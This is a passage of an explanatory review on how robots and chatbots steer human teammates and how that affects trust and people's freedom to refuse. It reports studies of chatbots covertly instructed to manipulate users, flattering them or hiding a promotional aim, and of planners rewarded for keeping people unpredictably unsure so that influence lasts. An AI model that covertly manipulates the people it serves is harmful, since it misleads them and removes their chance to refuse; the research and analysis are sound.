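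Over longer interactions, actions can become as effective as words. Most of Che and colleagues' participants worked out how each version of the robot behaved within a few crossings. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that when a pair carries tables repeatedly, the robot might do better to let the person have their way and watch the table miss the door, so that they see for themselves why the other direction is better. The team would have some bad runs at the start, which is acceptable if many more runs follow and nothing breaks.

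The attention a message demands also varies widely between these experiments. The table website waited for the participant to click, and Crandall and colleagues' players sent their messages at the beginning of each round, so nobody had to read while doing something else. In the real-time kitchen, every message took attention away from cooking, and a cook who already knew what to do next gained nothing from reading it. The crash cart was also used under time pressure, but its speech wasn't a burden, because a clinician who needs epinephrine has to search the drawers anyway and hearing "Drawer 1" is quicker than looking. The vibrating device demanded little attention for a similar reason, and also because its planner often sent no signal when the robot was too near the crossing point or too far from it for anyone to be in doubt.

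The experiments differ in whether people could check what the machine told them, and this difference is the hardest to interpret. Che and colleagues' participants could, because they were told after each practice crossing what the robot had intended, and in later crossings they could still see whether it slowed down as promised. The researchers also tested a false signal on their model of human behavior, in which the robot announced that it would go first and then braked. The model predicted that a person would briefly believe the announcement, then change their mind as the robot slowed. People playing with S# could check its messages in the next round. These messages describe what S# is planning to do, so it usually did what it said, whereas a sizable share of the human players broke some of their promises. The S# researchers estimate that if people had been as honest and as loyal to a working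 arrangement as S#, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as much as two copies of the program did.

Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast the results of their table experiment with an earlier driving study. In the driving study, messages that announced what the car was doing, such as braking, led to poor driving, while messages that gave the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, improved it. In the table experiment, which was run on a website, a bare instruction worked better than the robot's claim about itself, "I think I know the best way." Drivers could see the obstacle for themselves, but the website's participants couldn't see through the robot's sensor to check its claim. The studies also differ in the quality of the reason, since the robot's claim isn't much of one.

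If people doubt a claim because it lacks evidence, they should doubt a command for the same reason, yet everyone in the commanding robot's group turned the table its way. Perhaps a claim to know best makes listeners wonder whether it is true, while "Let's rotate the table clockwise" sounds like a request that a partner would normally go along with. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have made the robot look like an authority. They cite a simulated fire alarm in which people followed a robot labeled as an emergency guide, including some who had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier.

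Neither explanation requires the command to be right. In the table experiment, the command was always right because the researchers had decided in advance that clockwise was better. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran a pilot in which people predicted whether defendants would offend again, with advice from software that was right only 58% of the time. The advice didn't make people's answers significantly more consistent, and in a fair number of cases it led them to abandon correct answers.

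Something similar happened to the table robot's participants in the two-round test described earlier, in which the robot switched direction for the second round. People who had readily adapted in the first round had ended up turning clockwise, which the researchers scored as the better direction. In the second round, the robot pushed them toward the worse direction while claiming to know best, and nearly all of them followed it.

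## What each approach does to trust

The people who followed the table robot toward the worse direction relied on it when they shouldn't have. A questionnaire might not have shown this, because they could have followed the robot whether they rated it highly or poorly. Researchers use "trust" to mean how highly people rate a robot, whether they follow it, or whether they follow it at the right times, so two studies that measure different things can disagree about whether suggestion or steering earns more trust.

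### Rating a machine, relying on it and relying on it well

Most studies collect trust ratings, which record an attitude. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) uses a standard definition of trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Whether people accept a machine's advice shows their willingness to rely on it, which is different from that attitude.

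The most demanding meaning of trust is what the field calls appropriate reliance, which is following the machine when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and concluded that trust ratings don't measure it. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice.

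In most of those experiments, the person makes a decision, sees the machine's advice and then decides again. Researchers can calculate two scores from these decisions. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. Someone who switches to correct advice eight times out of ten but resists wrong advice only once out of five scores 0.8 and 0.2. A person who always follows the advice scores 1 and 0.

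The main table experiment can't measure self-reliance, because the robot's direction always counted as the better one. Everyone obeyed the command, but this shows only that they were willing to rely on the robot. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the typical test of appropriate trust is to vary how trustworthy the system is and see how much people rely on it. The two-round table test came close to this, and the people who had adapted in its first round showed almost no self-reliance in the second.

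Even so, much research still measures trust with one overall rating, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out. A single rating also hides differences between tasks. Sanneman and Shah describe a semi-autonomous vehicle trained mostly on highways, which deserves more trust there than on city streets.

### Why hidden influence can leave ratings unchanged

People can only rate what they have noticed. A spoken command gives them something to judge, including whether the robot is being bossy. If the robot instead steers a cook by leaving a plate on the counter, the cook can judge that only if they suspect the robot put it there for a reason. Otherwise, the cook's rating depends on how the rest of the game went.

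The game's result may largely explain how people rate their trust in an AI teammate. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 people each played a game with an AI teammate. Those who won gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, against 2.44 for those who lost or drew. With so few games, the difference wasn't statistically significant. If trust ratings follow results, a machine that steers people to a better score will also improve its rating, whether or not they would have approved of the steering.

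A better test keeps the machine the same and changes what people know about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people with money questions toward high-risk decisions. For about half of them, the interface began labeling manipulative replies after the third one and explained the incentive behind them. People without the labels rated the chatbot's intentions 5.02 out of 7, on the favorable side of the scale, even though the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. People with the labels rated its intentions 3.51.

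The labels told people that the chatbot was manipulative, so the lower rating partly reflects what they had just read. This supports the point about ratings, because the chatbot had the same instructions in both groups and only the information people received differed.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British participants talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a label identifying it as AI, which had no meaningful effect on how warm or manipulative they found it. At least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. They rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and 0.6 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale.

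The instructions revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so it isn't clear which of them people minded. Explicit suggestion reveals an aim but involves no concealment, so a robot that says "Let's rotate the table clockwise" might lose less goodwill than the chatbot lost through the disclosure.

Neither chatbot was a teammate, since one worked against its users and the other for a political campaign. A machine cook shares its partner's score, so the size of these drops probably doesn't carry over to teams, but the reason for them should. When people rate an opaque robot about as highly as a transparent one, or a silent robot about as highly as one that gives commands, the ratings can't show that the two are equally trustworthy.

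### What happens when people find out

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who chose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books the system had promoted and let them choose again.

| What the system did | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in naming promoted books | Change in share keeping their book, in percentage points |
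|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Chatbot listed them first, described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

By chance, 20% of people would have chosen a promoted book. The accuracy figure gives a score of zero to anyone who noticed no bias, and most people noticed none. Those who did notice correctly identified the promoted books 80% of the time when the chatbot argued without instructions to hide its aim, and 68% of the time when it had those instructions.

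Before the researchers revealed anything, between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. The quality of the books may also have helped. The catalog came from reader-made lists of the best books of the past two decades, and the researchers chose the promoted titles at random, so steered readers usually still got a decent book. A system that promoted worse products might not do as well.

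After the disclosure, the share of people keeping their books fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their books, so most of them still did. The search group was also asked to choose again and its choices barely changed, so being asked twice can't explain much of the fall.

Surprisingly, the group with the warning and labels changed its mind as much as the others. If openness protected trust, people who had known from the start should have had less to regret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label marked a book as sponsored without showing people that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. On this reading, a disclosure has to reveal both that the influence exists and how it works. A robot's spoken command largely does this automatically, because the words that influence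 the person also disclose the influence.

Smith and colleagues also told all participants about the chatbot's hidden aim at the end. Ratings of its advice fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who hadn't seen the labels. Both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start of the study. The experiment had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so the debriefing itself could have caused some of these declines, but the results suggest that one chatbot's hidden influence can reduce trust in other AI assistants.

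The labels lowered ratings of the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered people's stated intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Some people evidently thought worse of the chatbot but still planned to act on its advice.

These results are only a rough guide to teams. The book study involved a single session with little at stake and no shared payoff. A cook who learns that the plate was put there on purpose also learns that picking it up earned the team extra points, so the placement might seem more like help than manipulation.

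### Explanations from a machine teammate

Explicit suggestions can come with reasons, which sometimes raise trust. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, had 120 people play a search-and-rescue game with an artificial teammate that estimated how trustworthy they were. Every version that explained this estimate raised people's trust in the teammate and their satisfaction, but showing the estimate only as a graphic raised neither. The explanations were about the person rather than the plan, though, so they resemble feedback more than reasons to change course.

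Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (2024). Their 44 participants, most with some experience in information technology, set up a small computer network in a simulator. They connected the cables while an AI teammate configured the devices. A hidden researcher typed the AI's messages from a script. Each participant worked with one version of the AI that showed its commands and explained why it was using them, and another that only announced when it was starting and finishing a task.

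People trusted the AI less when it explained itself (1.77 out of 5, against 1.96) and also rated it as less competent. The explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of what the AI was doing, and only 14% of participants asked for more information. Hauptman and colleagues suspect that the extra messages were a burden. Many participants already knew this kind of work, so they may have had little need for the explanations.

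The difference is small, and both averages are oddly low for a teammate following a researcher's script. A score of 1 meant strong disagreement with statements such as "The autonomous agent I worked with was trustworthy." Scores below 2 would make more sense if 1 had meant strong agreement, which would reverse the finding, but the paper describes the scale the other way. Either way, both versions spoke openly, so the study compares more talk with less and doesn't test implicit steering.

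Sanneman and Shah argue that explanations should bring trust into line with what a robot can do. If the robot is unreliable, an explanation shouldn't be judged by whether it raises trust. In their examples, a factory robot says "I correctly place items I move 90% of the time", or warns a coworker that it can't sense whether they are in its workspace. The warning might well lower the coworker's trust in the robot, and it would be a better explanation for that reason because the robot has a real limitation.

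By this standard, explanations have performed poorly. Raees and Papangelis found that making people think harder before accepting advice tended to improve reliance, but explanations based on similar examples or on the factors behind a prediction had no clear effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that confidence scores and explanations of this kind can make people rely too much on AI. In one case, written explanations helped non-experts spot disinformation but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

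Most of this evidence comes from people working alone at a screen, judging advice. It applies fairly directly to a teammate that recommends a route or a plan, as the treasure-hunting drones did. It applies less well to carrying a table together, where a person can quickly see or feel that something is going wrong.

### Group members who were secretly machines

People can miss an influence because they don't know a machine is present. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) put 224 university students into 97 online groups of three and gave each group ten minutes to outline a science-fiction film by text chat. Thirty groups were entirely human. In the others, one member was an AI that either supported people's ideas or challenged them. Only 25.5% of participants with a supportive AI and 31.6% of those with a contrarian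 one detected the AI.

The supportive AI changed how the groups talked. In 45.5% of its groups, an idea led to agreement and then to a proposal combining several ideas, compared with 20% of all-human groups. Yet its human partners gave about the same ratings as people in all-human groups for satisfaction with the teamwork and for how safe they felt taking risks, such as proposing an odd idea.

Satisfaction and the sense of safety both fell with the contrarian AI, even though most people took it for a human who kept disagreeing with them. Hiding an AI's identity therefore protects its ratings only while its behavior is pleasant. The contrarian AI's arguments also didn't significantly improve people's creative writing afterward.

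Jin and colleagues measured satisfaction and safety, which are related to trust but distinct from it. Their groups shared a task, which makes them closer to a human-machine team than the shoppers were. But the AI used words and hid its identity, whereas a robot at a table is obviously a robot. Their most transferable finding is that an agreeable partner can redirect a group's work without the change showing up in questionnaire answers.

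### Adapting to what the person wants

A machine can also earn trust by changing its own priorities. In a simulated search for threats by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an adviser recommended whether to send an armored robot into each building first. Doing so protected the person but took time, and people differed in how they weighed the two. Twelve engineering students each completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each of three advisers:

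- One assumed that the person shared its own priorities.
- One learned the person's priorities from their choices and used them to predict what the person would do, but gave advice based on its own.
- One learned the person's priorities and adopted them.

People most trusted the adviser that adopted their priorities, and they agreed with it most often. It scored significantly higher than the other two on the questionnaire after each mission. The adviser that used what it had learned only to make predictions did not do significantly better than the one that learned nothing. The prediction-only adviser is the closest of the three to a steering machine, which also models the person to pursue its own objective. The result suggests that people don't trust a machine more for understanding them if it doesn't act on their behalf, although a study of twelve students is too small to settle the matter.

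More agreement isn't necessarily a sign of more trust. In the model of human behavior that Bhat and colleagues use, a person with trust *t* follows a recommendation with probability

*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*,

where *q* is the chance that they would have chosen the same action without trusting the adviser. If *t* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, they follow it 80% of the time. If the adviser learns to recommend what they already favor, so that *q* rises to 0.9, they follow it 96% of the time with no change in trust. The students' separate ratings are therefore the better evidence that trust really rose.

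The model of human behavior also matters because a machine can exploit it. In earlier simulations by members of the same group, a person who distrusted the robot tended to do the opposite of what it recommended. The robot could then steer the person by keeping trust low, unless the designers gave it an extra reward for gaining trust. Bhat and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a distrustful person falls back on their own judgment, and by giving the machine the person's priorities.

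Adopting someone's priorities makes sense when the disagreement is about values, such as how much time a soldier's safety is worth. In the table task, the disagreement comes from what the person doesn't know about the robot's sensor. A robot that adopted the person's preferred direction might well earn more trust, but it would leave the mistake uncorrected and lower the pair's score.

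## What a person needs in order to refuse influence

A robot that adopts a person's direction gives them nothing to refuse. A robot that tries to change their direction does, and neither the team's score nor a trust rating shows whether the person could have said no. To refuse influence, a person needs to:

1. notice it
2. understand its aim
3. have another option
4. be able to take that option at a bearable cost
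5. have the machine respect their choice

Four cases from the kitchen and the table show how a person can meet some of the first four conditions without meeting the others. The fifth depends in every case on how the machine responds to a refusal.

| | Plate left beside a cook | Onions blocked by the machine | Proposal with a true reason | Command repeated without a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notices it** | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
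| **Understands the aim** | Unlikely | Not if it looks like clumsiness | Yes | Knows what the machine wants, but not why |
| **Has another option** | Yes | Not while the machine stands there | Yes, if the machine goes along | Yes, if the machine goes along |
| **Cost of taking it** | Almost nothing | A wait or a detour | The time it takes to listen | More time with each repetition |

Philosophers debating nudges worked out much of what a person needs in order to refuse influence. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people are more likely to pick one of them, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that preserving freedom of choice requires both leaving every option open and making the influence easy to resist. The person must be able to easily notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it triggers. Time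 pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction and deference to authority all make this harder. If an influence leaves the options open but is hard to resist, Saghai calls it a "behavioural prod" instead of a nudge.

Several of those obstacles are normal working conditions for a cook in a real-time kitchen. The same plate on a counter could therefore be a nudge in a slow game and a prod in a fast one. In a reply to critics, Saghai (2013) tests only for such obstacles, holding that a person can easily resist an influence unless the influence itself or their situation seriously gets in the way.

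### Does a person have to notice?

De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can easily resist a nudge they know nothing about. In their example, a chief executive who wants employees to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years, looks for the healthier option and takes it, unaware that anyone arranged the shelves to influence him. De Marco and Douglas conclude that he has easily resisted the nudge.

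They also separate three kinds of fact a person might know. In the kitchen, these would be that there is a plate on the counter, that a plate within reach makes people more likely to serve soup, and that the machine put it there for that reason. The cook can see the plate without knowing the other two facts. Even then, a cook determined to fetch onions can walk past it, just as Jacob passes the snacks.

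The argument works for people who already know what they want, but many teammates don't. Saghai distinguishes influences that oppose a person's preference, support it, or create one where there was none. The test of easy resistance doesn't apply to the last kind, because an indifferent person has no wish to do otherwise. The cook who dropped an onion to plate the soup may have been indifferent, since players want to score points but may not care which of them does the plating.

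Noticing also matters for the fifth condition. Jacob can avoid the snacks every day, but he can't ask the chief executive to stop. A cook who doesn't know about the steering can't object to it, so the machine has no objection to respect. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot user may recognize manipulation and follow the advice anyway, or reject the advice without identifying the manipulation.

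Steering is easier to notice when it conflicts with what the person is trying to do. Saghai cites psychological evidence that a mismatch between people's aims and their behavior tends to draw their attention. Someone who wants onions will notice a machine blocking the way to them, and someone turning a table will notice that it hasn't moved. The plate causes no such conflict, so the cook can change jobs because of it without noticing its influence.

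### Understanding what the influence is for

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, call a nudge transparent if the person can reasonably be expected to work out both its purpose and how it influences them. The words "look right" painted on a London street are transparent in this sense, but stripes on a Chicago road that make drivers feel they are speeding up are not, because drivers slow down without knowing why.

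By this standard, blocking the onions is only half transparent. The partner can see the machine blocking them, but not whether it means to steer the partner to tomatoes or is simply in the way. A bare command to turn the table clockwise makes the intention clear but not the reason for it. Adding a true reason fixes this, provided the person can understand it.

Understanding an influence doesn't always let a person avoid it. Hansen and Jespersen mention the relaxing music that airlines play during boarding. Passengers can easily guess what it is for, and it calms them anyway. Their more extreme example is the sentence "you are now breathing manually", which makes readers immediately start controlling their breath.

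Knowing the aim of an influence can even make it harder to refuse. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer who enrolls staff in a pension plan by default and tells them the purpose is to increase their savings. Some employees may take the disclosure as expert advice and find it harder to opt out. Similarly, a robot that explained why it turned clockwise might persuade people who would have ignored the turn alone.

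Whether an explanation reduces a person's freedom depends on how it persuades them. Saghai counts rational persuasion as entirely noncontrolling, because the listener can judge the reasons and accept them willingly. If a robot explained that it had to face the door to see it, a person who found this convincing and turned the table would still have been able to refuse. Saghai holds that deception makes an influence hard to resist even when the influence takes the form of information, because people expect whoever is informing them to be truthful and so lower their guard. An explicit suggestion therefore gives people more control only if it is true and they can judge it. The table robot's claim to know the best way was true by the experiment's scoring, but participants had no way to check it.

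### Having another option

Saghai compares a person's options before and after an attempt to influence them. The plate adds an option for the cook, while blocking the onions removes one until the machine moves.

The table case is less clear because neither partner can turn the table alone. If the robot would otherwise have gone along with the person, holding out takes away the person's option to turn it counterclockwise. If the robot disagreed from the start, it is only declining to help, which the person is also free to do. The person's freedom then depends more on how long the disagreement lasts than on which moves are open to them at a given moment.

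Hansen and Jespersen point out an inconsistency in the usual defense of nudges. Supporters justify nudging by arguing that people are fallible and often act against their considered preferences. But they also reassure critics that anyone who dislikes a nudge can reject it, which assumes that people are alert and clear-headed. The same inconsistency arises with machine teammates. Designers have a machine steer a person because the person has missed something about the task, so the designers can't also assume that the person will notice the steering and reject it.

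### What refusing costs at the table

Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the table robot's planner a reward of 15 points for the person's preferred position and a discount factor of 0.9. If refusing the robot stalls the table for *n* steps, the person's choice is then worth 15 × 0.9^*n* points.

| When the robot yields | Value of the person's choice | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15 | 0 |
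| After one stalled step | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| After three stalled steps | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Never | 0 | 15 |

The person has the same wish and the same formal right to insist in every row. With the robot that never yields, they can keep refusing indefinitely, but the table stays in the room for as long as they do.

A person who refuses loses the same number of points whether the robot pushes or talks, because a command also takes a step. If the robot says "Let's rotate the table clockwise" three times before giving way, the person ends up with 10.9 points, the same as if it had pushed three times. In this respect, a person is freer to refuse a silent robot that yields after one clash than a talking one that yields after three. Speech has an advantage here only if it helps the robot learn sooner that the person means no.

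A stubborn robot can also make it sensible to accept a plan that the person thinks is worse. Suppose they believe the robot's direction is worth only 12 points. If they give in after the first clash, they expect 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 points. Holding out is worth slightly more, 10.9 points, if the robot yields after three stalled steps, but only 9.8 if it yields after four, so in that case they should give in. Their agreement is then evidence of how stubborn the robot is, but little evidence of which direction they prefer. In practice, they wouldn't know the robot's rule either, so after two stalled steps they couldn't tell whether one more would be enough.

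The planner described earlier holds out longer when more points are at stake, so refusing is hardest when the robot's scoring rates the person's choice as much worse than its own. That is reasonable if the scoring is right. But if the designers left out something that matters to the person, such as a sore shoulder, the robot will persist longest when its scoring is most wrong.

The points leave out some burdens, such as annoyance and the awkwardness of contradicting a partner. They are also based on the assumption that both partners care equally about time. Even one stalled step may matter a lot to a worker whose supervisor counts finished tables.

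### Having the machine respect the choice

Nudge theory barely covers the fifth condition, because a cafeteria doesn't move the food again after a customer walks past. A machine teammate can respond to a refusal by trying something else. For example, if a cook ignores the plate, the machine may block the onions a minute later.

To respect a refusal, the machine has to stop pursuing the aim the person refused, at least until circumstances change. Yielding each time may not be enough. For example, a table robot might give way after one clash but start every new table with the same belief about its partner. The person then has to refuse again at every table and loses 1.5 points each time. After ten tables they have lost 15 points, as much as a whole table is worth.

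*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* explains why the pressure tends to come back. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on what they do. The incentive remains when the payoff is shared, since the system still gets a higher reward when the person does what it calculates to be best. Placing a plate to steer a teammate takes only a moment, so even a small chance of success makes it worthwhile.

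A designer could have the machine remember refusals and treat each one as binding for a time. The machine would then need to tell a refusal from an oversight. That is fairly easy after a spoken proposal, because the person can answer "no, my way," and the machine can interpret the reply if its designers have programmed it to listen. If the machine instead sets out a plate as a hint and the cook ignores it, the cook may have rejected the idea or may never have seen the plate.

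### Is hidden influence manipulation?

It seems natural to call an influence manipulation if people can't refuse it because they don't know about it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition separates manipulation from coercion, since people know when someone is threatening them. The plate is a covert influence if the cook never suspects anything, but it is less clear that it exploits a weakness, unless not knowing the scoring rule counts as one.

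Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because some of it is open. In one example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. His tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Defenders of that view can answer that she either gave in to pressure too strong to resist, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits very well, because she could have gone and he did work on her feelings to stop her.

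Klenk's other objection is that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would be manipulating a gullible buyer but not an alert one, although he does the same thing to both. The definition also shifts responsibility to the victim, who could have prevented the manipulation by paying more attention. Klenk worries that policymakers would then choose to educate the public instead of regulating manipulators.

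Counting attempts to hide an influence as manipulation, even when they fail, would avoid that problem, but Klenk notes that some defenders of the hidden-influence view explicitly reject this change. It would also fit steering agents badly, since the cooking agent never tried to conceal its aim. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the middle position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can mislead in particular cases.

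Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates a person if they want the person to do something and don't care whether their method shows the person any reasons there are for doing it. By this test, the agent that leaves the plate is manipulative, because nothing in its objective rewards showing the cook that soups they deliver count double. The robot that says "Let's rotate the table clockwise" is also manipulative, even though it speaks openly, because its planner chooses the sentence for the points it is likely to bring and would choose it whether or not it revealed a reason.

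Klenk doesn't use "manipulation" to condemn, so the verdict on a polite request is less harsh than it may seem. Klenk suspects that careless influence is often acceptable, for instance when parents deal with small children. Designers can apply the test to the machine's objective before anyone uses the machine, without waiting to see who notices the influence. The test also suggests a remedy, which is to reward the machine for showing people the reason.

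### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. Lawmakers can amend this wording and the European Commission issues guidance on interpreting it, so a designer should check for amendments and guidance before relying on the 2024 text.

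A program has no purposes in the human sense, so "purposefully" is hard to apply to it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, suggests that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. That would exclude influence that happens by chance but include the steering planners described earlier, which use a person's predicted reaction to choose a move. This definition is a proposal from researchers and doesn't bind courts.

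The ban requires significant harm, so an ordinary steering teammate would almost certainly fall outside it. The plate may well lead a cook to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, without their knowing why, but the result is a soup worth double points. A person who gives in to the table robot ends up with the table facing a different way. Neither outcome is close to significant harm, and losing the chance to refuse is unlikely to qualify by itself.

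The answer could be different in a warehouse. A robot there might learn that it can speed up a shift by leaving heavy boxes where a coworker will lift them without waiting for help. The method is the same as with the plate, and the robot's objective may still be only the team's output. But if the coworker is likely to injure their back, the harm requirement could be met. The remaining questions would be whether the technique was purposefully manipulative and whether it impaired the coworker's ability to make an informed decision.

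## Whether explicit suggestions leave people freer to refuse

Because the law leaves most steering of teammates alone, designers have to decide for themselves whether a machine should speak or steer. One argument for speaking is that it lets people say no. It has four premises:

1. People can't refuse influence they don't notice.
2. Words make influence noticeable.
3. People who notice influence are better able to resist it.
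4. An open proposal puts less pressure on a person than silent steering does.

If all four are true, a robot that says "Let's rotate the table clockwise" leaves its partner freer to refuse than one that silently keeps turning it. There is evidence for and against each of them.

### Drivers who learned to ignore a car

The car in the driving game described earlier scored better when the human driver went slower, but the car never announced this. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 45 people play the game online and 10 people drive in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and picked their response from a menu. Participants first practiced without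 the car until they reached expert scores, so that later gains wouldn't just reflect better driving.

The car slowed people down at first. By the final encounters, online participants passed it significantly more often than at the start, and in-person drivers got significantly farther along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely gave way even at the beginning, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

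These drivers apparently resisted by learning to predict the car's moves. Someone who expects the car to merge can change lanes early without knowing why it merges. As De Marco and Douglas argued about nudges, people can resist influence without knowing its purpose, so the first premise is too strong if "notice" means understanding that someone is steering them. But it helped that the drivers could see the car cutting in and that a running score on the screen showed how much they lost by slowing down.

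A cook gets neither kind of help from the plate on the counter. Picking it up raises the team's score, so nothing prompts the cook to look for a pattern. If the machine's scoring were wrong, the cook might see a disappointing final score but could not trace it to the plate. The first premise is therefore closer to true for teammates than for these drivers.

### Robots that people can't predict

The researchers treated the car's fading influence as a fault to correct. They reasoned that people adapt once they can anticipate a robot, so they tried three ways of making the car harder to anticipate. The first added random variation to its movements, within a safety limit. The second rewarded it for getting into situations unlike those of earlier encounters. The third rewarded it for keeping the other driver unsure whether it would avoid a crash.

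In that last method, the car maximizes R + λH(*b*), where R is its ordinary reward, *b* is the driver's belief that the car is programmed to avoid collisions, H is the entropy of that belief, and λ sets how much the driver's uncertainty counts. Suppose that cutting in the same way every time has a reward of −20 and leaves the driver 90% sure that the car will avoid a crash, which is an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A more erratic maneuver has a reward of −22 but leaves the driver 50% sure, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If λ is 5, the totals are about −17.7 and −17, so the car drives erratically.

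In simulations with five types of artificial driver, this method slowed every type more than the original planner did. The researchers then tested it with 11 people who walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks for a tower, while a drone crossed their path. Each person made 25 crossings with each of two drones. The standard drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between backing off early and backing off late, and it spent significantly less time backing off. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the standard drone, but the change from the first eight crossings to the last eight wasn't significant.

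In their later journal paper, Sagheb and colleagues had 20 people drive alongside a simulated car that planned for how drivers adapt. The car kept its influence on drivers across more than 25 encounters better than cars using the older methods did.

This work gives the first premise some indirect support. If people escape a robot's influence by predicting what it will do, a designer who wants the influence to last has a reason to make the robot less predictable, and a randomly varying distance was enough to do that. The drone's advantage also came from people being unsure whether it would stop in time, and someone who waits for that reason hasn't agreed that the drone should go first. The drone was rewarded only for its own speed, so it wasn't a teammate, but the same reward term could be added to a teammate's objective.

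A robot that states its aim truthfully is much less unpredictable in this way. A partner who has heard "Let's rotate the table clockwise" knows which way the robot will turn and can plan around it.

### Influence hidden in words

The second premise is clearly true of a short command but much less true of a conversation, as with the shoppers who missed a chatbot's sales pitch. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 replies. It flattered them, claimed to have human memories, and described one hotel warmly while giving its rival a single plain sentence. Participants could click a flag on any message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with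 it 77% of the time.

Even people looking for manipulation can disagree about where it is. Smith and colleagues, who built the warning labels described earlier, had two researchers independently label 100 chatbot replies, and the two agreed only moderately. A language model given the same task hardly agreed with either of them. The experiment therefore required the chatbot to choose a tactic before writing each reply and displayed that choice as the label, which is information ordinary users don't have. The two coders in *AI Watchdog* agreed on 91% of the replies they checked, but the scripts there called for blatant examples, such as a chatbot that fondly remembers the smell of bread.

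An explicit suggestion can also persuade people for reasons they can't see. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people with investing experience rank three anonymous drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The screen showed the AI's ranking next to the participant's. Participants didn't know that the researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance.

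For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their background and values while keeping the same facts and recommendation. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. People who received tailored arguments didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, likable or correct than the others did. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their choices.

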